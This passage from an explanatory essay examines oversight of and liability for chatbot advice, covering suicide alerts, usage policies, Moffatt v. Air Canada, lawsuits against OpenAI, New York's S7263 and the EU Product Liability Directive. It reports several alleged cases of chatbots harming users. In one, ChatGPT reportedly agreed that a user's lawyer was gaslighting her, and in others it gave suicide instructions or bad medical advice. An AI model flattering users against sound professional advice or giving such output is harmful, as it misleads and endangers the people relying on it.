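Suppose 1,000 people at risk confide in a chatbot, and its replies lead 100 of them to seek help. The developer then adds alerts that reach a friend or relative for 81% of those who confide, the same share as in the earlier example. One in ten of those alerts leads to help that the person would not otherwise have sought. If 20% of the 1,000 stop confiding, about 145 people get help (80 through the chatbot's replies and 65 through alerts). If half stop confiding, about 90 people get help, fewer than the 100 before the alerts.

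These numbers are invented, and neither OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact nor the Singapore paper measured how many people stop confiding. Yeo warns that intrusive monitoring could make pupils hesitate to engage honestly. The paper also tentatively suggests that pupils insulted the chatbot because the conversation seemed private. The same feeling of privacy may help a pupil mention trouble at home. The teachers who rejected Krullaars' live view thought it damaged trust, but their impression doesn't show what pupils held back.

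Trusted Contact limits the problem by letting users choose who is alerted and by keeping the chat private. But people with nobody to name get no benefit, and they may be among those who most need an alert. Teenagers have less choice, because the alert goes to the parent whose account is linked to theirs. If a pupil is afraid to go home, that parent could be the worst person to tell, and a school counsellor would usually be safer.

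Alerts are easiest to justify when an adult user has agreed to them in advance and they go to a friend. Referring a user to the police needs more justification, because the user hasn't agreed to it and a mistake can do more harm.

### What developers would have to publish

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Outsiders would learn little from a total number of referrals alone. They would need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those a person read, and how many led to a message to a parent, a contact or the police. They would also need to know how often the alerts were justified and how long the slowest notifications took.

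Developers can publish at least some figures of this kind. OpenAI reported that a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive images as its existing system, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. A similar figure for suicide alerts would show whether reviewers were spending their time on conversations with people at risk, but not how many such people both the old and new systems missed.

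Missed cases are the hardest to count. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning and the classifier catches 90% of them, a random sample of 100,000 unflagged users would include only about 15 missed cases. Reading that many people's conversations would be slow and would seriously intrude on their privacy. Clinicians could instead concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold, add a smaller random sample, and check whether the classifier had flagged anything before known deaths and attacks.

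Working backwards requires records that developers may resist sharing. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over information about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's interactions with its products, and the company is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). An independent body could examine such records in confidence and publish only its findings.

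Even complete records of alerts wouldn't show whether alerts help, because some people would have found support anyway. A developer could test this by inviting a random half of its adult users to set up a trusted contact, while leaving the feature available to everyone in the settings. Researchers could survey both groups, asking whether they had felt suicidal, whether anyone had checked on them, whether they had found help, and whether they had kept anything from the chatbot. If the invited group reported as many suicidal thoughts as the other group but mentioned them to the chatbot less often, the alerts would be discouraging some people from disclosing them.

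## Who answers when chatbot advice does harm?

Oversight sometimes fails, and then someone has to bear the loss that bad advice causes. Suppose a student, Priya, asks the chatbot on her college's website when she must apply for a $4,000 grant. It tells her 15 March, but the deadline is 1 March. She applies on 10 March and gets nothing. The college licensed the chatbot from a software firm, which built it on a large developer's model, so three organisations had some control over the answer.

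### What the developers' policies require

Anyone who builds on a large developer's model must accept that developer's usage policy. The strictest of the three main policies is Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. It requires a qualified person to meaningfully review any recommendation in a high-risk area, and to be free to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The reviewer stays responsible for its accuracy, and the recipient must be clearly told that AI helped to produce it. High-risk areas include advice on someone's legal rights, diagnosis and treatment, specific investments and personal taxes. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, from the tracking site ConductAtlas, dates the policy to 12 November 2026 and lists education, housing and public benefits among the other areas.

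The contract requires prior approval, though not always from a second person. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, but needs a licence only where the law requires one for the work. If Ruth's chatbot runs on Claude and she knows the housing rules well, she can review its reply herself, but she has to tell her client that AI was involved.

If a housing charity put Claude on its website to answer tenants' questions about their own cases, the rule would require someone to review each answer first. Oddly, Tom can get an unreviewed answer from the same model in Anthropic's own app, because the rule is most naturally read as covering people who advise others. One defense is that tenants trust a charity more than a general chatbot, but the developer is still asking its customers for a safeguard that it doesn't provide to its own users.

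OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". The policy doesn't define that phrase, which could mean reading every answer or helping to write the chatbot's instructions. Google's policy, from December 2024, covers automated decisions but has no specific rule on advice.

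| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Tailored advice that requires a licence; automated high-stakes actions | Recommendations in high-risk areas | Automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights |
| Human involvement | A licensed professional for advice; human review for actions | A qualified person reviews the advice first | Human supervision |
| Telling people about AI | No general duty, but the AI may not claim credentials | Required | No general duty, but no deceptive claims that a human wrote it |
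| Education | Named as an area for high-stakes actions | On ConductAtlas' list | Not among the examples |

The Google column comes from Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which also allows exceptions, such as when benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harms.

None of these policies clearly required Priya's college to check the date. Stating a deadline doesn't require a licence, and the chatbot made no decision about her. If it had also rejected her late application automatically, OpenAI's policy would have required human review. Anthropic's policy might apply because education is on the list, but repeating a date from a web page is not really a recommendation.

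Even a policy that requires review is a weak form of oversight. The developer can suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but it can't easily see whether a solicitor read an answer before the client did. Priya isn't a party to the contract and usually couldn't enforce it. The policies may also be meant partly to protect the developer. When OpenAI introduced its wording on licensed advice in October 2025, the law firm Baker Donelson pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask the model legal and medical questions, and described the changes as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

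### Why Air Canada had to pay

The best-known ruling on a deployer's responsibility is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he used the airline's chatbot while booking a flight to her funeral. It told him he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. When he tried, the airline said the chatbot was wrong and the fare couldn't be claimed after travel.

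Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone wrong information that causes them a loss when they reasonably rely on it. According to Mondaq's *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline mainly defended itself by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and by arguing that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website.

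The tribunal called the first argument "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. A company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The second argument failed because the airline couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages, essentially the difference between the two fares.

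The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought its analysis rather superficial. The decision also leaves open how far a company could protect itself through its terms and conditions, because Air Canada referred to its terms without giving the tribunal a copy. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to airlines, or on why the chatbot made the mistake.

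A court that followed this reasoning would probably side with Priya. She had good reason to trust the college's website, and the college can't blame her for not finding the page with the right date. The college would have a stronger defence if it had emailed her the correct deadline a week earlier, or if it could show that someone regularly tested the chatbot's answers about aid. Priya would also have to show that she would have received the grant if she had applied on time. If the college had only 100 grants for 300 equally good applicants, she lost a one-in-three chance, and courts differ on whether to compensate people for a lost chance.

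### Lawyers and people who represent themselves

Professionals are generally held responsible for chatbot mistakes they pass on. Courts have punished many lawyers for citing invented cases, and some now also hold people other than the brief's writer responsible. *OpenAI slår ifrån sig*, a Swedish news report from Realtid, describes a federal judge in San Francisco who fined a law firm's supervising partner in May 2026 after a junior lawyer cited fabricated cases. The judge also reprimanded the partner and ordered training in the ethical use of AI. Elish worried that blame lands on the person with the least control, but this ruling shifted blame towards someone who could change how the firm works.

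Large firms with plenty of staff to check a brief have made such errors too. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, admitted in April that one of its filings in a New York bankruptcy case contained several AI errors, including misquoted cases.

Many people who use chatbots for legal work have no lawyer to share the blame with. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies in which software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves. Such software makes mistakes, and using AI to write a filing isn't misconduct. But a person who cites an invented case in a filing is responsible for it, even if they didn't know that chatbots invent cases. Courts can consider inexperience when setting a penalty, but the other side still has to pay someone to answer the filing.

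Users can also lose a legal protection without making any mistake in court. Privilege normally keeps what a client tells a lawyer confidential, even from a judge. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that privilege didn't protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case. Claude isn't a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy gave him little reason to expect confidentiality, and his lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. The result might have been different if they had. Tom could have the same problem if he tells a chatbot something damaging about his tenancy and his landlord's lawyer later asks for the conversation. Nobody would compensate him, because the chatbot's advice could have been correct.

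### What people allege against developers

Courts have said much less about developers than about lawyers. Most of the claims against them remain allegations:

| Case | Allegation | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | A defective product gave a 16-year-old detailed suicide instructions | Apparently nothing yet on fault |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot's design contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims could proceed; the parties then settled |
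| Soelberg's estate v. OpenAI | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | The case can continue alongside a related one |
| *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT practised law without a licence | Nothing on fault as of October 2026 |
| Eight US states v. OpenAI | The company misled people about ChatGPT's safety | Nothing on fault |

In *Raine*, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company argues he broke its terms, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act. OpenAI's defence would be more convincing if the user were an adult asking about a tax form rather than a teenager thinking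 of suicide, who is in no state to follow a contract.

*Garcia* came closest to producing a general rule. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was at fault. The ruling in the Soelberg case was narrower still. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the suit duplicated one in a California state court.

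*Nippon Life* is about ordinary legal advice. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and signed away any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her that she couldn't. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) summarises what the insurer alleges happened next. She uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it agreed. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to help produce at least 44 filings, one of which cited a nonexistent case. The court refused to reopen her claim. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for $10.3 million, according to The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026).

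If these allegations are true, a qualified person had already given Dela Torre the right answer, and she preferred the chatbot's. Her opponent, who never used ChatGPT, is now asking for money. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Realtid, it argues that ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. Air Canada had argued that its chatbot was responsible, whereas OpenAI says the user is. OpenAI's argument is a reasonable answer to the charge of practising law, but ChatGPT could still be badly designed.

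Nippon Life may also have picked the less suitable law. Illinois has one statute that bars unlicensed people from practising law and another, from 1917, that bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish thinks the second is the obvious fit for a company whose chatbot gives legal advice, but Nippon Life relied on the first. The insurer could therefore lose without the court deciding whether a company may offer such a chatbot.

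Legal claims over medical advice are starting to appear too. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida man says ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. He will presumably have to show that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the chatbot, which a chat log can't prove.

The eight states have an easier task in this respect, because consumer protection laws usually let a state act against misleading claims without proving that a particular answer injured a particular person. Iowa, Kansas, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts on 14 October 2026. They allege that OpenAI made misleading safety claims, that ChatGPT gives harmful medical advice, and that OpenAI created a public nuisance. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*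 (2026) says the states want changes to how ChatGPT operates, civil penalties, damages, and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, said that no system is perfect and pointed to protections such as parental controls and break reminders.

### New York's bill and the EU's directive

Lawmakers disagree about whether the deployer or the developer should be liable for harm. New York's bill S7263 would make whoever "owns, operates or deploys" a chatbot liable and exempt outside developers that only license their technology. OpenAI would therefore be liable for ChatGPT, but if a clinic licensed the same model for its own chatbot, the clinic would be liable.

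The bill changed a great deal in May 2026:

| | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Substantive advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional |
| Who can go to court | Anyone harmed, for damages | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |
| Does telling users it is an AI help? | No | No |
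| If a user tricks the chatbot | No special rule | The operator isn't liable |

Kristen Gonzalez, the sponsor, had argued in March that people should have the right to seek damages from a chatbot that poses as a professional (*NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*). The amended text doesn't give them that right, but they can complain to the attorney general. The amendment also addresses an objection in The Business Council's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) that the original bill covered companies whose chatbots never claimed to be doctors or lawyers.

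The Senate sent the bill back to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 without having voted on it, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*. New York's two-year session ends at the end of 2026, and a bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Neither version would help Priya, because telling students about grants isn't a licensed profession.

In November 2026 New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required operators of generative AI to display a notice that its output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she objected to a single rule for every system, including those that produce art or fiction. ChatGPT already carries such a notice, so the veto probably makes little difference to its users. Under the bill, operators could have cited the notice when someone relied on a wrong answer and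 blamed them for it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and puts liability mainly on the developer. A firm that puts its own name on a chatbot and presents itself as the maker can also be treated as the maker. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A company can't use contract terms to avoid this liability. If it refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court will presume that the product was defective.

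The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so Priya couldn't use it even if her college were in Europe. Tom could try to use it if he got bad advice about his chest, but not if he only lost money because of a wrong deadline.

Even then, a court would have to decide whether wrong advice makes a chatbot defective. The directive's preamble says that information isn't a product. An Austrian newspaper column once told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. A developer could compare its chatbot's answer to that column. The patient could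 reply that the newspaper worked as a newspaper should, whereas software that is supposed to recognise an emergency and doesn't has malfunctioned. The patient's argument seems stronger for a chatbot sold for health advice than for a general one.

### Who would pay for Priya's grant

The simplest remedy is for the college to accept Priya's late application. It can do this if the grant is its own money, but not if a government fund set the deadline. If the college refuses, her best claim is against it, because she dealt with the college and it chose to put the chatbot on its website. A public college may have some immunity from such claims.

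The college would then turn to the software firm. Who should ultimately pay depends on where the mistake arose. If the college had left last year's deadline on its website, it has little basis for a complaint against the firm. If the page was right and the firm's software retrieved an old copy, the firm is at fault. If the software retrieved the right page and the model gave the wrong date anyway, the firm might blame the model developer, which probably warned in its terms that the model's output can be wrong.

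The contract may matter more than any of this. Suppose ten students each lose $4,000 and the contract caps the firm's liability at one year's fee of $12,000. The college would bear the other $28,000, even if the firm caused the whole problem. A college that wants a higher cap has to negotiate it before signing.

| Party | Main duties when advice goes wrong | In Priya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Not to mislead people about safety; in the EU, to compensate people whom defective software injures | Probably owes her nothing |
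| Software firm | To follow the model developer's policy and deliver what it promised the college | May owe the college money, up to the cap |
| College (deployer) | To take reasonable care that its chatbot is accurate; to arrange any review that the policy requires | Her best chance of compensation |
| Professional who passes on AI advice | To check it first and answer for it | An aid officer who repeated the wrong date could face discipline, but the college would normally pay |
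| User | To check what they file in court or act on | Bears the loss if nobody else does |

The EU AI Act and the laws on therapy chatbots add duties for developers, deployers and professionals, but neither would reliably get Priya her money back.

### Does liability improve oversight or make advice scarcer?

Supporters of liability expect a company that must pay damages for bad advice to try harder to prevent it. Critics, including the companies that opposed New York's laws, expect such a company to stop offering the advice. Either can happen, depending on the liability rule.

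Suppose that the college's chatbot saves $15,000 a year in staff time, and that without checks it costs ten students $4,000 each. Checking its answers every week would cost $10,000 and prevent eight of the ten losses. A college that considers only its own budget would respond like this:

| Rule | What the college does | The college's gain | Students' uncompensated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never pays | Keeps the chatbot, doesn't check | $15,000 | $40,000 |
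| It pays if it was careless, as in *Moffatt* | Keeps the chatbot and checks | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| It pays for every mistake | Drops the chatbot, which would lose it $3,000 a year | $0 | None from wrong answers |

The last rule can leave students worse off by depriving them of good advice. If the chatbot also prompts 30 students a year to claim a $4,000 grant they would otherwise have missed, dropping it costs them $120,000 a year. The college has too little reason to keep the chatbot, because it pays for the mistakes but doesn't receive the money that good answers bring to students. This is the best argument against making deployers pay for every error, and it is stronger for Tom, who has fewer alternatives at ten in the evening.

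The middle rule works well in this example because everyone who loses money is compensated when the college is careless. In practice, few people will sue over a few hundred dollars, and many never find out that the advice was wrong. If only one student in ten claims, a careless college can expect to pay $4,000, less than the $10,000 that checks would cost. A state attorney general can act for many people at once, which is a good reason to allow public enforcement even where individuals can sue.

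The Business Council asked New York to exempt AI that a licensed professional uses or directly supervises. The exemption would give clinics a financial reason to involve a doctor. But it could encourage the empty approvals that Green criticises, unless clinics had to show that their doctors catch mistakes.

There is little good evidence on how liability affects chatbots. Thubron reports that after the Raine family sued, OpenAI made several changes, including no longer letting ChatGPT discuss suicide with under-18s. That suggests lawsuits can change a product quickly, although OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and lawmakers. Sanctions against lawyers have had a less obvious effect. More than half of the matters on the public tracker of AI-invented material date from 2026, after years of published penalties. Perhaps there would have been even more without the penalties, since far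 more people now use chatbots to write court documents.

Liability could discourage developers from looking for danger. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find the first argument harder to make about the Tumbler Ridge account, which its staff had read. If a company is liable only for dangers it knows about, it can reduce its legal risk by having staff read fewer conversations. Courts can weaken that incentive by asking what a careful company would have found, and by treating a reasonable system of alerts and review as evidence in the company's favour even when it misses a dangerous user.
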